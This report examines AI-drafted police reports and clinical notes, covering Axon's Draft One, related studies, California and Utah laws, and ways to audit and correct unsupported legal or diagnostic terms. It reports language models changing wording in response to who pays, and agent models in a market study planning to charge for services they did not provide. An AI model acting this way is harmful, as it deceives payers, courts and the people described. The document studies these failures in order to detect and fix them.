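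Axon's product manager told Police Magazine that the model's "creativity is turned down to zero." He probably meant the temperature setting. A temperature of zero should reduce random embellishment but can favor stock phrases, as described earlier.

### What Axon says about training

Axon says in its marketing paper that agencies' data is "not used to train future Axon AI models." It also says that it trained Draft One with "the best training resources available," but doesn't name them. Both statements could be true if Axon used text from elsewhere, or if "trained" only means that its staff wrote good instructions. The product manager's account fits the second reading, since he describes instructions that "teach" the model to turn a transcript into a report. Kulkarni and colleagues also describe a prompt, and they don't describe any fine-tuning on agencies' reports.

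Axon uses some agencies' data to develop products, through a voluntary program that also supplied the reports for its quality study. Outsiders can do little to check what else it does. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2026) points out that outsiders know little about the prompt or any fine-tuning. He also notes that Axon has an interest in how reports describe Tasers and other police equipment because it sells them, although he doubts that any company is slanting its drafts yet.

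*Responsible AI in criminal justice* describes fine-tuning for policing as rare. On this evidence, Draft One should not be treated as a model trained on stop reports, although the general model behind it was probably trained on some police language from other sources.

### What Axon's quality study rewarded

Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* describes a double-blind study of 118 finished reports. Officers wrote half of them alone and half by editing a Draft One draft. Twenty-four outside experts in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion scored the reports from 1 to 5, with two scores for each report.

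| Average score | Officer alone | With Draft One |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |

Only the gains in terminology and coherence were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.033 and 0.019. But Axon tested five qualities, which made a chance finding more likely, and neither result meets the 0.01 threshold that a common correction for five tests requires. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the sample as 113 pairs of reports, but Axon's fuller account has 59 reports in each group and does not pair them. The two groups covered different events, so some of the difference could come from the incidents.

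The experts scored terminology by judging whether the language suited the report's intended use and its readers, including members of the public. A former prosecutor might give full marks to "made a furtive movement toward his waistband" because reports often use such language. The score would be the same whether the man was reaching for a gun or a phone. The other scores offer only partial protection. Objectivity covers unsupported opinions, so an expert could mark down "acted suspiciously," but a specific, false detail would pass.

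The study also counted "very active" words about suspects, such as "run" instead of "walk." Reports written with Draft One scored 0.76 on this measure and officers' own reports scored 1.9, a significant difference. This is mildly reassuring, since "fled" helps justify a stop and "walked away" does not. But a transcript seldom shows how fast someone moved, so the drafts may have contained fewer such words because the model lacked information about what the suspect did.

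Axon (2024) reported that its racial bias studies found no significant difference between races in the number of incriminating words. Because those studies compared one group of suspects with another, they could not show whether the words were true of either group.

### An independent study of 80 reports

Independent studies of Draft One have been less favorable. Officers who used it told Axon that it saved them about 22 minutes per report, but a randomized trial, *No Man's Hand* (2024), found no improvement in writing speed. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2026) then tested report quality in *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report*, published in May on CrimRxiv, an online archive for criminology papers.

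The study's 92 reviewers were all sergeants or higher, with an average of 21.8 years' experience approving reports. They made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from a randomized trial, without knowing which ones involved AI. According to an ACLU article on the study, 20 of the reports were written with Draft One.

The reviewers rated the two kinds of report about equally overall but rated the AI-assisted ones lower for accuracy (p = 0.038). The estimated effect would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. These ratings measure perceived accuracy, not the number of errors when checked against the recording.

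The accuracy result also has the same weakness as Axon's results, because accuracy was one of six qualities tested. All six estimates were lower for the AI-assisted reports. Adams and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.031 for that pattern, which is the chance of six coin flips all landing the same way. But a reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities, so the estimates are not as independent as coin flips.

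Axon took its terminology scores as a sign that Draft One's language was more accessible to all readers, but Adams and colleagues used text analysis and found the AI-assisted reports more complex and harder to read. The reviewers' ratings did not reflect that difference, which suggests that experienced readers may not notice when a report is harder for the public to understand. Axon's experts may have given higher scores to language that sounded professional.

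Reviewers could identify the AI-assisted reports no better than by guessing. They rated those reports as less complete but approved about 22 percent of the reports in each group. A supervisor's approval is therefore weak evidence that an officer has properly filled the gaps in a transcript.

Neither study measured how often reports contained legal phrases that the facts did not support. Both sets of results are consistent with Draft One making such phrases either more common or less common.

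### Ferguson's argument about suspicion

In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson argues that AI drafts could change the recorded grounds for a stop or arrest. In a shorter piece, *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, he raises the possibility of biases from "a reliance on past police reports." A model trained on many accounts of lawful stops may learn the details they usually contain and supply them for a stop that lacked them.

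In a review of the longer article for the law journal Jotwell, Mary Fan explains that Ferguson thinks predicted details could cover up a lack of probable cause. He also warns that the software's wording could obscure or alter the timing of events. If an officer opened a car door and then smelled marijuana, a draft that reversed the order would give the officer a reason for opening the door.

Ferguson is also concerned about how officers complete the draft. An earlier abstract, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, compares the result to a "Mad Libs" of suspicion, referring to a game in which players fill in the blanks in a ready-made story. In the example of the man with the phone, a blank for the reason for the stop would make the report more complete by reminding an officer who had seen a bulge to mention it. It would also prompt an officer who lacked a good reason for the stop to think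 of one, perhaps after a search had turned something up.

A blank in a drafted report resembles the queries that hospitals send to doctors. It is more open than the checkboxes on New York's old stop form because the officer has to find the words. Other tools could give more specific prompts. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* expects that software may soon read a witness statement and list the "points to prove" for a particular offense that the statement does not address. The list could remind an investigator to ask a forgotten question, but it would also show which facts would make a weak case look stronger.

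Ferguson's concern about blanks applies to Draft One even if the model adds nothing of its own, because the officer supplies the suspicion. His concern about past reports is less persuasive, because it depends on what the model learned, and there is no good evidence that Axon trained it on such reports.

### Copied reports and recorded speech

Fan points out that officers were copying and pasting their reports long before Draft One, often changing little except names and dates. New York's stop reports, which repeatedly mention bulges, show how similar human accounts can be. An AI draft might improve on them because it starts from what people said during the encounter. If a driver refused a search, the refusal should be in the transcript even if the officer would prefer to leave it out.

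This is a good argument about consent, threats and confessions, which people usually express aloud, but it is less convincing about "furtive movement" or "blading," which describe what an officer saw, often before anyone spoke. The transcript contains such details only if the officer mentions them.

Axon's guide encourages officers to explain their observations and decisions aloud while the camera is running. An officer who says "he's got a bulge on his right side" before a frisk leaves better evidence than one who writes it down afterward, knowing the result. But it is still the officer's own description, and officers could learn which phrases to say for the camera. A draft that repeats the phrase would match the transcript without showing that there was a bulge.

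Software that also processes the video could help. *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes one such product, Code Four, which roughly 165 agencies use. A model with access to the video might record that a man's hand stayed on his phone. But it might also interpret an unclear movement as a reach for the waistband, a judgment that an audio-only model has to guess at or leave to the officer.

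According to Fan, Ferguson accepts that much report-writing is already formulaic but argues that it still matters who writes the first version. An officer who has to write the account takes responsibility for it, and the prospect of paperwork may discourage a weak arrest. Losing that deterrent would be a drawback of AI drafting even if every draft were accurate, though a tool that saves no time would leave the deterrent in place.

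### Why the first draft matters

Suppose the finished report says a man "reached toward his waistband." If the first draft had a blank there, the officer added the phrase. If the phrase was already in the draft and nobody said anything similar on the recording, the model may have added it. A researcher needs the first draft to tell these cases apart and count them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025 using public records and the company's manuals. It found that the system did not save the first draft. When an officer copied the text into another company's records system and closed the browser tab, the draft disappeared. An Axon product manager had said that this was "by design," because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The activity logs recorded when an officer requested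 a draft and signed the acknowledgment, but not which words the officer changed.

Some departments could not list the reports that involved Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for these reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because each one carried a searchable disclosure.

Failing to save AI drafts can also hurt officers. In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that they would not accept narratives written with AI. In their memo, which appears in FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*, they cited an otherwise excellent report that named an officer who was not at the scene. An officer who had sworn to that report could blame the software in court but would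 have no draft to prove it. The prosecutors also worried that officers would miss such small errors when reviewing a lot of material on a deadline.

The prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, also urged caution about AI-written police reports (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). In Arizona, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

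Axon has since added a setting, dated December 2025 in its guide, that keeps the original draft. It is off by default. Even when it is on, Axon does not store the notes that an officer types or dictates before the model writes the draft. The log records only that the officer provided notes. If an officer's notes included "furtive movement," the phrase would appear in the saved draft with no record that it came from the officer.

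Draft One's other safeguards test whether officers engaged with the text at all. Departments can require officers to change 10 to 40 percent of the words, but moving words around counts as a change. They can also have the software insert absurd sentences that officers must delete, such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels." An officer could delete all of these sentences and still miss a false statement about a man's hand.

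### The laws in California and Utah

California has the more demanding law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 as Penal Code section 13663. Each police agency must have a policy requiring AI-assisted reports to name every AI program used and carry this statement: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign the report to verify that they have reviewed it and that its facts are true.

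The agency must keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. The audit trail must identify who used the AI and which video and audio went into the report. Under the law, a draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a defense lawyer could not simply treat an error in it as the officer's own earlier account.

These duties let a reviewer compare the draft with the final report, but the reviewer may still be unable to tell which terms are unsupported. The law defines a first draft as a narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence" and does not expressly require agencies to keep the notes behind it. The audit trail must identify the footage, but this section does not require the agency to keep the footage. If the agency deletes the recording before the review, the reviewer could learn that the phrase about the waistband came from the draft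 but not whether the man reached for anything.

California also bars vendors from selling, sharing or otherwise using an agency's information except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. Vendors may still access the data for "accuracy improvement, or system refinement." The section does not specify whether that includes training a model on the reports.

Utah's earlier law requires less. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or S.B. 180, took effect on May 7, 2025. Agencies must have a policy stating which generative AI tools employees may use, for which tasks, and why they need to review the results. A report or other record written partly or wholly with such tools must include a disclaimer, and its author must certify having read it and reviewed it for accuracy. The law does not require agencies to keep drafts.

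A 2026 bill, S.B. 205, would have made Utah's agencies publish their AI policies online. The policies would have had to list each tool's safeguards, such as minimum editing requirements, and state whether officers could switch them off (Utah Legislature, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026). The state senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but the house struck its enacting clause on March 6, which killed it, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (*Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026). The bill would not have required departments to keep the drafts that show what officers changed.

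## How to test whether a threshold term is supported by fact

To check whether a man "reached toward his waistband," a reviewer has to compare that phrase in the police report with evidence from outside the report. A saved first draft can show whether an officer or the software wrote the phrase, but not whether it is true. The scores developers usually give AI-written records don't require outside evidence, and some rise when a model uses the phrase.

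### Why the usual scores miss the problem

Developers often score an AI note by its similarity to a clinician's note about the same visit. If clinicians write "acute respiratory failure" too freely, a model that does the same will score higher than a more careful one. Clinicians' notes are flawed references in other ways too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the visits. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Not all of these were clinical errors, since a concise note can properly leave details out. But some notes stated a guess as fact, such as one that turned "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis.

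Scoring a model by its agreement with billed codes rewards it for matching whatever the hospital billed. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) describes also using that agreement as a training reward. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) treats the billed diagnoses as the truth about a visit. In its tests, a language model plays a doctor answering a coder's questions and is told to prefer the "authoritative" billed diagnoses wherever the transcript is ambiguous. If a hospital had billed for low sodium that nobody treated, the simulated doctor would probably confirm the diagnosis.

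Reviewers can also rate a term highly because it sounds right, as happened with Axon's terminology scores. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, tested letters that ask an insurer to approve a treatment in advance, and praised the models' "well-structured medical necessity arguments." They also credited the models with accurate diagnoses, but a rating of the argument alone would be just as high for a patient who did not need the treatment. General quality ratings are a weak check too. The scores that Liu and colleagues used barely changed when a doubtful diagnosis was added to a record.

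### Comparing each term with independent evidence

The most direct test starts with a written definition of the fact that each term names. For "hyponatremia," it might require a low sodium reading and some sign that a doctor acted on it. A reviewer who has not seen the AI's text then uses laboratory results, treatment records or video to decide whether the fact was present in each event. Only afterward does the auditor look at whether the model wrote the term. Two rates summarize the result:

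- Unsupported-term rate = events with the term but not the fact ÷ all events without the fact
- Omitted-term rate = events with the fact but not the term ÷ all events with the fact

In the earlier invented example, writers with an incentive had an unsupported-term rate of 40 percent (360 of 900 events) and an omitted-term rate of 10 percent (10 of 100). An auditor needs both rates, because a model that never writes the term has an unsupported-term rate of zero but misses every real case.

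Some evidence will be inconclusive, such as a dark video that may or may not show a bulge. The auditor should count those events separately and show how much the rates would change if all of them supported the term or if none did.

A high unsupported-term rate means readers cannot rely on the term. The rate does not show whether the cause was the training, the template or the prompt.

In *One note in three*, the most detailed check of this kind on commercial AI scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three products, which produced 565 notes. One AI model proposed possible errors and dropped those it rated unimportant. That model and a second one then tried to refute the rest from the transcript, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3 percent of the notes. Two of the products described physical examinations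 in notes of telephone visits. One note recorded a heart tracing as performed in the clinic that day when the doctor had only planned it, which could support a charge for a test that was not done.

That 31.3 percent depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of the same 1,295 possible errors that passed review rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. A physician who checked a sample upheld 20 of the 21 errors that had passed the strict review, but also upheld all nine that had been rejected. The strict review may have discarded real errors, or the physician may have tended to accept anything already flagged. An auditor comparing two models therefore has to apply the same standard to both.

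A transcript can also make a true statement look unsupported. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) distinguishes between what therapists could have learned from the conversation and what they learned by watching, handling or measuring the patient. How a patient walks, for example, is "seen, not said." A reviewer with only the audio would mark a correct description of a limp as unsupported, or a police officer's accurate description of a bulge.

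Omissions are harder for software to detect than added or altered statements. Fox and colleagues tested AI judges on pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. When the error was an added or altered statement, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, depending on the judge's design, but when it was an omission, they did so in only 50 to 63 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods still found only 36.9 percent of notes with omissions. Someone auditing threshold terms has an advantage because they already know which facts to look for.

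People disagree about omissions too. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions in AI-written hospital summaries. At least one of them considered 56.4 percent clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 28.4 percent. An auditor who required one clinician's judgment instead of both would count about twice as many omissions.

### How many events an audit needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether one scribe writes "acute respiratory failure" without support more often than another. It wants to be able to tell a rate of 5 percent from a rate of 10 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the scribes are equally good, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which statisticians call 80 percent *power*. The number of events needed for each scribe is approximately

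n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve for that false-alarm risk and that power. The squared sum is about 7.85, so

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 432

All 432 events must be ones without respiratory failure. If a fifth of the sampled patients have it, the hospital needs 540 patients per scribe.

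This assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. The opposing attorneys in Abrams and Choi's study disagreed on 171 of 1,311 police stops, or about one in eight. If two reviewers each make mistakes at a rate *e*, independently and equally often in both directions, they disagree in 2*e*(1 − *e*) of cases. If that equals one in eight, *e* is about 6.7 percent.

If a single reviewer with that error rate judges each event, a true rate of *p* is measured as 0.067 + 0.866*p*. The two scribes' true rates of 5 and 10 percent would be measured as 11.0 and 15.4 percent, which narrows the gap from 5 points to 4.3. To keep its 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the hospital would need about 955 events per scribe. With the original 432, the chance falls to about 47 percent. For the better scribe, more than half of the terms marked unsupported would be reviewers' mistakes.

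If two reviewers judge every event and a third settles their disagreements, the number needed falls to about 516. This lower number is valid only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Two doctors who both accept a loose definition of respiratory failure will make the same mistakes, and counting their disagreements won't reveal them.

Software could check more events than people can, but it also makes errors. Researchers writing in Vital City describe models trained on 2,858 New York police encounters that experts had already audited. Using the words spoken on video, the models correctly classified whether a person was detained or free to leave about 80 percent of the time. If a program checked a threshold term with the same accuracy, the hospital's comparison would need about 3,200 events per scribe.

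### Changing only the stake

To test whether an incentive affects the wording, an auditor can give a model the same event twice and change only the financial or legal consequences of the record. One copy of a medical transcript might name an insurer that pays more for a complication, and the other an insurer that pays a flat rate. For a police report, the auditor could change the charge or the stated purpose of the report. The model should receive each version in a separate session, as in *LLMs on Trial* (2025), so that it cannot compare them.

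The test runs the model on the same events under two insurers, one of which pays more when the threshold term appears. If the term appears more often under that insurer, the model is responding to the incentive, because the events are identical. Reusing events also reduces the number needed. If switching to the better-paying insurer leads the model to add an unsupported term in 7 percent of events and remove one in 2 percent, about 280 events are enough for 80 percent power.

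Some differences between the two reports are legitimate. A report on drunk driving should describe the driver's speech, while a report on a broken taillight may not need to. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) deals with a similar difficulty in legal reasoning. Its tests ask about different articles of law, such as the right to private life and the ban on torture, using the same facts from a human rights case. The correct verdicts can differ, so a changed verdict is not necessarily an error. For a threshold term, the auditor should compare how the two reports describe the same movement, not which topics they cover.

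*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest medical test. Models rated the urgency of 352 children's emergency visits on a five-level scale, first from the clinical facts alone and then with one added line about insurance, language or other circumstances, which the prompt told them to ignore. Across all the added lines, a base version of the model Qwen changed its rating in 16.02 percent of cases, and a version fine-tuned for this task did so in 5.27 percent.

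| Line added to the case | Base Qwen: less urgent | Base Qwen: more urgent | Fine-tuned: less urgent | Fine-tuned: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |

The last row shows that adding that a patient speaks English changed the base model's ratings about as often as adding that the patient has no insurance, so much of the effect may come from adding any line at all. A test of whether payment affects the ratings should therefore compare records that name different insurers, rather than comparing a record that names an insurer with one that has no insurance line.

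Aljohani and colleagues included two checks worth copying in other audits. First, they ran each model five times on identical cases and dropped one model that gave the same answer all five times in only 3.72 percent of cases. Second, they added facts that should affect the answer. When the added line described an active seizure, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case, so its consistency was not just a failure to respond to new information.

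An audit that uses only clear-cut events may miss demographic bias. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models pairs of emergency calls that differed in one detail about a person's race, gender or religious appearance. On a five-level priority scale, the average shift was 0.015 levels for violence in progress and 0.207 for ambiguous calls. An audit of "furtive movement" should therefore include many ambiguous gestures. The study's 19,800 outputs came from only 15 pairs of scenarios, so they are weak evidence of how the models would treat other kinds of calls.

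The wording of the stake can matter as much as the stake itself, so an auditor should try several plain wordings. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), GPT-5-mini changed nearly all its decisions about allocating medical care when researchers described a person's circumstances in moralized terms instead of neutral ones. The effect of wording also varies by model. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), a clinician's framing raised simulated patients' scores on a 24-point depression scale by an average of 0.32 points compared with a narrative framing. The increase was 0.74 points for DeepSeek-V3 and undetectable for GPT-4o-mini.

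A model can pass this test and still write unsupported terms. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) had language models play experts selling services. Models told to be self-interested and models with no stated objective both planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. An auditor who compared only those two groups would have found no difference.

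Auditors can also reverse the test by keeping the charge fixed and changing the fact. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases in which one version lacks a condition that the charge requires. After fine-tuning on such pairs, Qwen scored about 99 percent on new pairs. But on a different collection of cases, it classified the charge as established in 96.5 percent of the cases with insufficient evidence, up from 63.0 percent before fine-tuning. The model had probably learned features of the constructed pairs rather than how to weigh the evidence.

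### Comparing models trained on different records

To show that the training records themselves taught a model to overuse a term, the developer needs the two-copy comparison of records described earlier, with the same amount of fine-tuning for each copy. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is not enough, because any fine-tuning changes a model. Fine-tuning made the model's answers steadier in the triage study and made verdicts less sensitive to missing evidence in the Chinese cases, although neither set of training examples was designed to secure a payment.

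Records that differ only in the writers' incentive may be hard to find, but a rule change can supply them, as Medicare's 1988 price change did for economists. A developer could train one copy of a model on notes written before a term's price changed and another on notes written after, then give both the same new transcripts and compare their outputs. Repeating the comparison for a term whose price did not change would help separate the effect of the rule from other changes over time.

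Suppose that, between the earlier copy and the later one, the unsupported-term rate rises from 6 to 14 percent for the better-paid term and from 5 to 8 percent for the other term. The estimated effect of the price is (14 − 6) − (8 − 5), or 5 percentage points. This assumes that the two rates would otherwise have risen by the same amount, which would be wrong if, for example, new medical guidance had loosened the definition of only one term.

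The rule should also not change the record's format. New York's 2016 stop form replaced many ticked boxes with written explanations, so models trained on reports from before and after it would differ because of the format as well as the rule. The developer should also train each copy several times with different random starting points, because even thousands of outputs from one pair of copies represent only one comparison of training.

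### Measuring repeated wording

Repeated wording can be a sign that a term may lack factual support, even without video or laboratory results. An auditor can search a model's reports for long identical phrases, much as Fagan and Geller looked for recurring combinations of reasons in police stops. The search should cover paraphrases too, because a model could use five different phrases for "rectangular bulge" and still report one for everyone.

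Some repetition is harmless, as it is in officers' own reports. Templates repeat their headings, and a low temperature setting makes any model's output more uniform. Where independent evidence is available for a sample of reports, the likelihood ratio from the earlier example can show whether a standard phrase is informative. If a model mentions a bulge in 60 percent of reports where the video shows an object and 55 percent where it doesn't, the ratio is about 1.1, and the phrase is almost no help in judging whether the person was carrying something.

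Another approach is to remove names, times and places from ten reports and ask a reader to match them to ten videos. Guessing would get one right on average. If the reader does little better, the reports don't describe their events specifically enough to tell them apart, although the officers could also have relied on something the cameras missed.

### Looking inside the model

When a model writes "acute respiratory failure" for a patient who is breathing normally, it may have failed to detect the normal breathing, or it may have detected it and written the term anyway. Researchers can look for the difference in the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Outside auditors can't do this for most commercial products because they don't have access to those numbers.

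For their criminal cases, Wang and colleagues took pairs that Qwen had judged correctly and averaged the difference between its hidden states for the two versions. They then added this average to the hidden states for new cases in which the model had wrongly found the charge established. This moved the model toward the right answer, most clearly around its 22nd layer. Reversing the difference generally had the opposite effect, and random changes of the same size had much less effect. Sufficiently strong directions fitted to each case could produce the correct verdict in 70.6 to 83.2 percent of the wrongly decided cases.

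The model's hidden states therefore contained information about the missing legal condition that the model had not fully used in its verdict. But the same change weakened correct findings that a charge was established. The researchers reduced this damage by removing the part of the change that most affected those findings, but could not eliminate it. This suggests that the model does not cleanly separate the fact from the verdict. The altered cases were also partly machine-written, so some of the difference could reflect their style.

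In real records, a threshold term such as "respiratory failure" usually appears alongside the condition it names, so a program trained to detect the condition in a model's hidden states might only be detecting the phrase. A test would therefore need charts that describe the condition in plain measurements without the phrase, charts that use the phrase but give normal measurements, and charts with both or neither. If changing the model's internal signal for the measurements also changed its use of the phrase, the model would be relying at least partly on the measurements. If its use of the phrase stayed the same, that would suggest the model uses the phrase regardless of the measurements, but the researchers might also have found the wrong signal.

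Nobody appears to have published results from this experiment on medical or police records. The experiment also could not verify a fact that was missing from the model's input. If nobody on the audio recording mentioned the man's hand, only the video can show whether "reached toward his waistband" is true.

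## Ways to correct the wording

If an audit finds that a model writes "acute respiratory failure" for patients who are breathing normally, the developer can change the training records, the training method or the format of the notes, and the hospital can change what it rewards. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on threshold terms in medical or police records, so the evidence comes from medical coding, web text and small experiments with artificial habits.

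### Better labels and fewer stock phrases

A developer can train the model on reviewers' answers instead of on the bill or a supervisor's approval. The reviewers decide from laboratory results, treatment records or video whether the fact was present. This may not take many examples. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on 67 of their expert-coded notes, and its F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.57 when it was trained to write each code followed by its description. A version trained to write only the codes scored zero. Because the experts worked from the notes, the model got better at coding the text, whether or not the text was true.

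Competent reviewers disagree, which limits what relabeling can achieve. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) compared two teams that had coded the same 110 medical visits. Of all the codes that either team assigned, 73 percent were assigned by both. After a clinical audit removed the codes that nobody could defend, that share rose only to 77 percent. Most of the disagreement was therefore between defensible answers, so a developer who trained a model on one team's labels would also teach it that team's style. For threshold terms, it would be safer to keep both reviewers' judgments and set aside the cases where they differ.

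Labels can also include the evidence behind them. *Code Like Humans* (2025) describes MDACE, a public collection of 4,000 human-checked links between diagnosis codes and passages in clinical notes. According to *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), each link stores the code, its description and where the passage begins and ends. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) proposes training on such passages, which should discourage a model from assigning codes that the text does not support. But if a doctor wrote "hyponatremia" for a passing low sodium reading, the link would lead to that word rather than to the sodium result and treatment needed to show that the diagnosis was justified.

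Removing stock phrases takes less work than relabeling. A developer can delete records that contain a phrase, or *down-weight* them by multiplying their effect on training by a number below 1. In the earlier invented example, writers used the term T in 360 of 900 events without the fact F. To reduce how often the model used T in those events from 40 to 5 percent, the developer would have to give every record with T a weight of about 0.08. That weight would also apply to the 90 accurate uses, so the model's use of T when F was present would fall from 90 to about 42 percent. T would become more reliable, but the model would omit it from more than half the events where it belonged. Down-weighting only the unsupported uses would avoid this, but someone would first have to check the records against independent evidence.

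Deleting only the stock sentence may be better than deleting the whole record. *FLUX* (2026) reports that removing noisy lines from web pages kept more useful text than discarding the pages, and produced better models. But in a stop report, the stock sentence may contain the only reason the officer gave. A model trained on what remained could learn to describe stops without giving a reason.

### Marking each record with its purpose and payer

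A developer can label each record at the top instead of removing it, for example with "written for billing; insurer pays more for complications." The model can then learn different wording for each label. Suppose half the records come from writers who use T in 40 percent of events without F, and half from writers who use it in 5 percent. A model that could not tell the groups apart would learn a rate of 22.5 percent. Labels could let it learn both rates, and the clinic could always request notes under the second group's label.

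The clinic would have to use that label regardless of the patient's insurer. If the software filled in the real insurer instead, the model would have learned from the labels to change its diagnoses according to who was paying.

The best evidence that models can use such labels comes from *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put the source website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the last 10 percent. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched the average test score of a model trained without addresses on 50 percent more text. Scrambled addresses also worked, so the label seems to help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A code for a hospital or payer might help in the same way.

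The labels also changed what the model wrote. It answered 60.9 percent of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 percent when it began with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made toxic text less likely.

Gao and colleagues dropped the labels at the end of training because a model trained only on labeled text did worse when used without labels. With professional records, the unlabeled portion would probably shape the model's default wording, so it should come from records that reviewers have checked.

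Labels can be better than filtering when flawed records also contain useful material. *Introspective X Training* (2026) found that a model learned more from mathematics texts of mixed quality, each labeled by quality, than from the best texts alone. That paper aimed to improve performance, though, and does not recommend the method for suppressing something. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with specific labels on 60 billion word fragments matched one trained without labels on 100 billion, while broad labels made no noticeable difference. However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages that labels made models worse at identifying the kind of text from a short passage.

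None of these experiments used professional records. A further problem with such records is finding enough that were not worded to meet a billing or legal threshold. If payment depended on the wording of every note in the collection, no label would identify honest wording. Notes from a health system that does not pay by diagnosis would provide a contrast, but they would also describe different patients and be written in a different style.

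Source labels could help a developer trace a model's unwanted behavior to its training data. *DebugLM* (2026) describes training a model to name the dataset behind a response, so that developers can remove or filter that dataset. Because the labels identify whole datasets, they might lead a developer to one hospital's notes but not to a particular false diagnosis.

### Asking for the habit during training

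In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction that openly requests the unwanted habit to the training examples. For clinical notes, the instruction might be "Use the diagnosis that pays most, even if the findings do not support it." The developer removes the instruction when the model goes into use.

In the invented example, training on the writers' records pushes a model's use of T toward 40 percent when F is absent. If the instruction alone makes the model use T that often, its predictions already match the records, so training doesn't push the rate higher. The model can still learn everything else in the notes. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose a similar explanation for their results.

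In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers to math problems, half in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model later answered other questions in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. With inoculation, which meant adding "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only, it reliably answered in French. Records written with and without an incentive form a similar mixture, but a developer can't tell them apart as easily as Spanish and French.

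Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a problem closer to threshold terms. They trained Llama 3 to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 on a dataset in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Training with an instruction to score ambiance reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. The same method might help a model that has learned to associate "bulge" with a lawful stop.

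Small changes in the instruction can matter. In an experiment on flattery, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made inoculation much less effective. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions generally worked better if they produced more of the unwanted behavior before training, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. This could be a problem for professional records, because a model may refuse to write a false diagnosis. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to bring out harmful traits, possibly for this reason. The paper's alternative is to train a small add-on to produce the unwanted behavior, attach it while the model learns the task, and then discard it.

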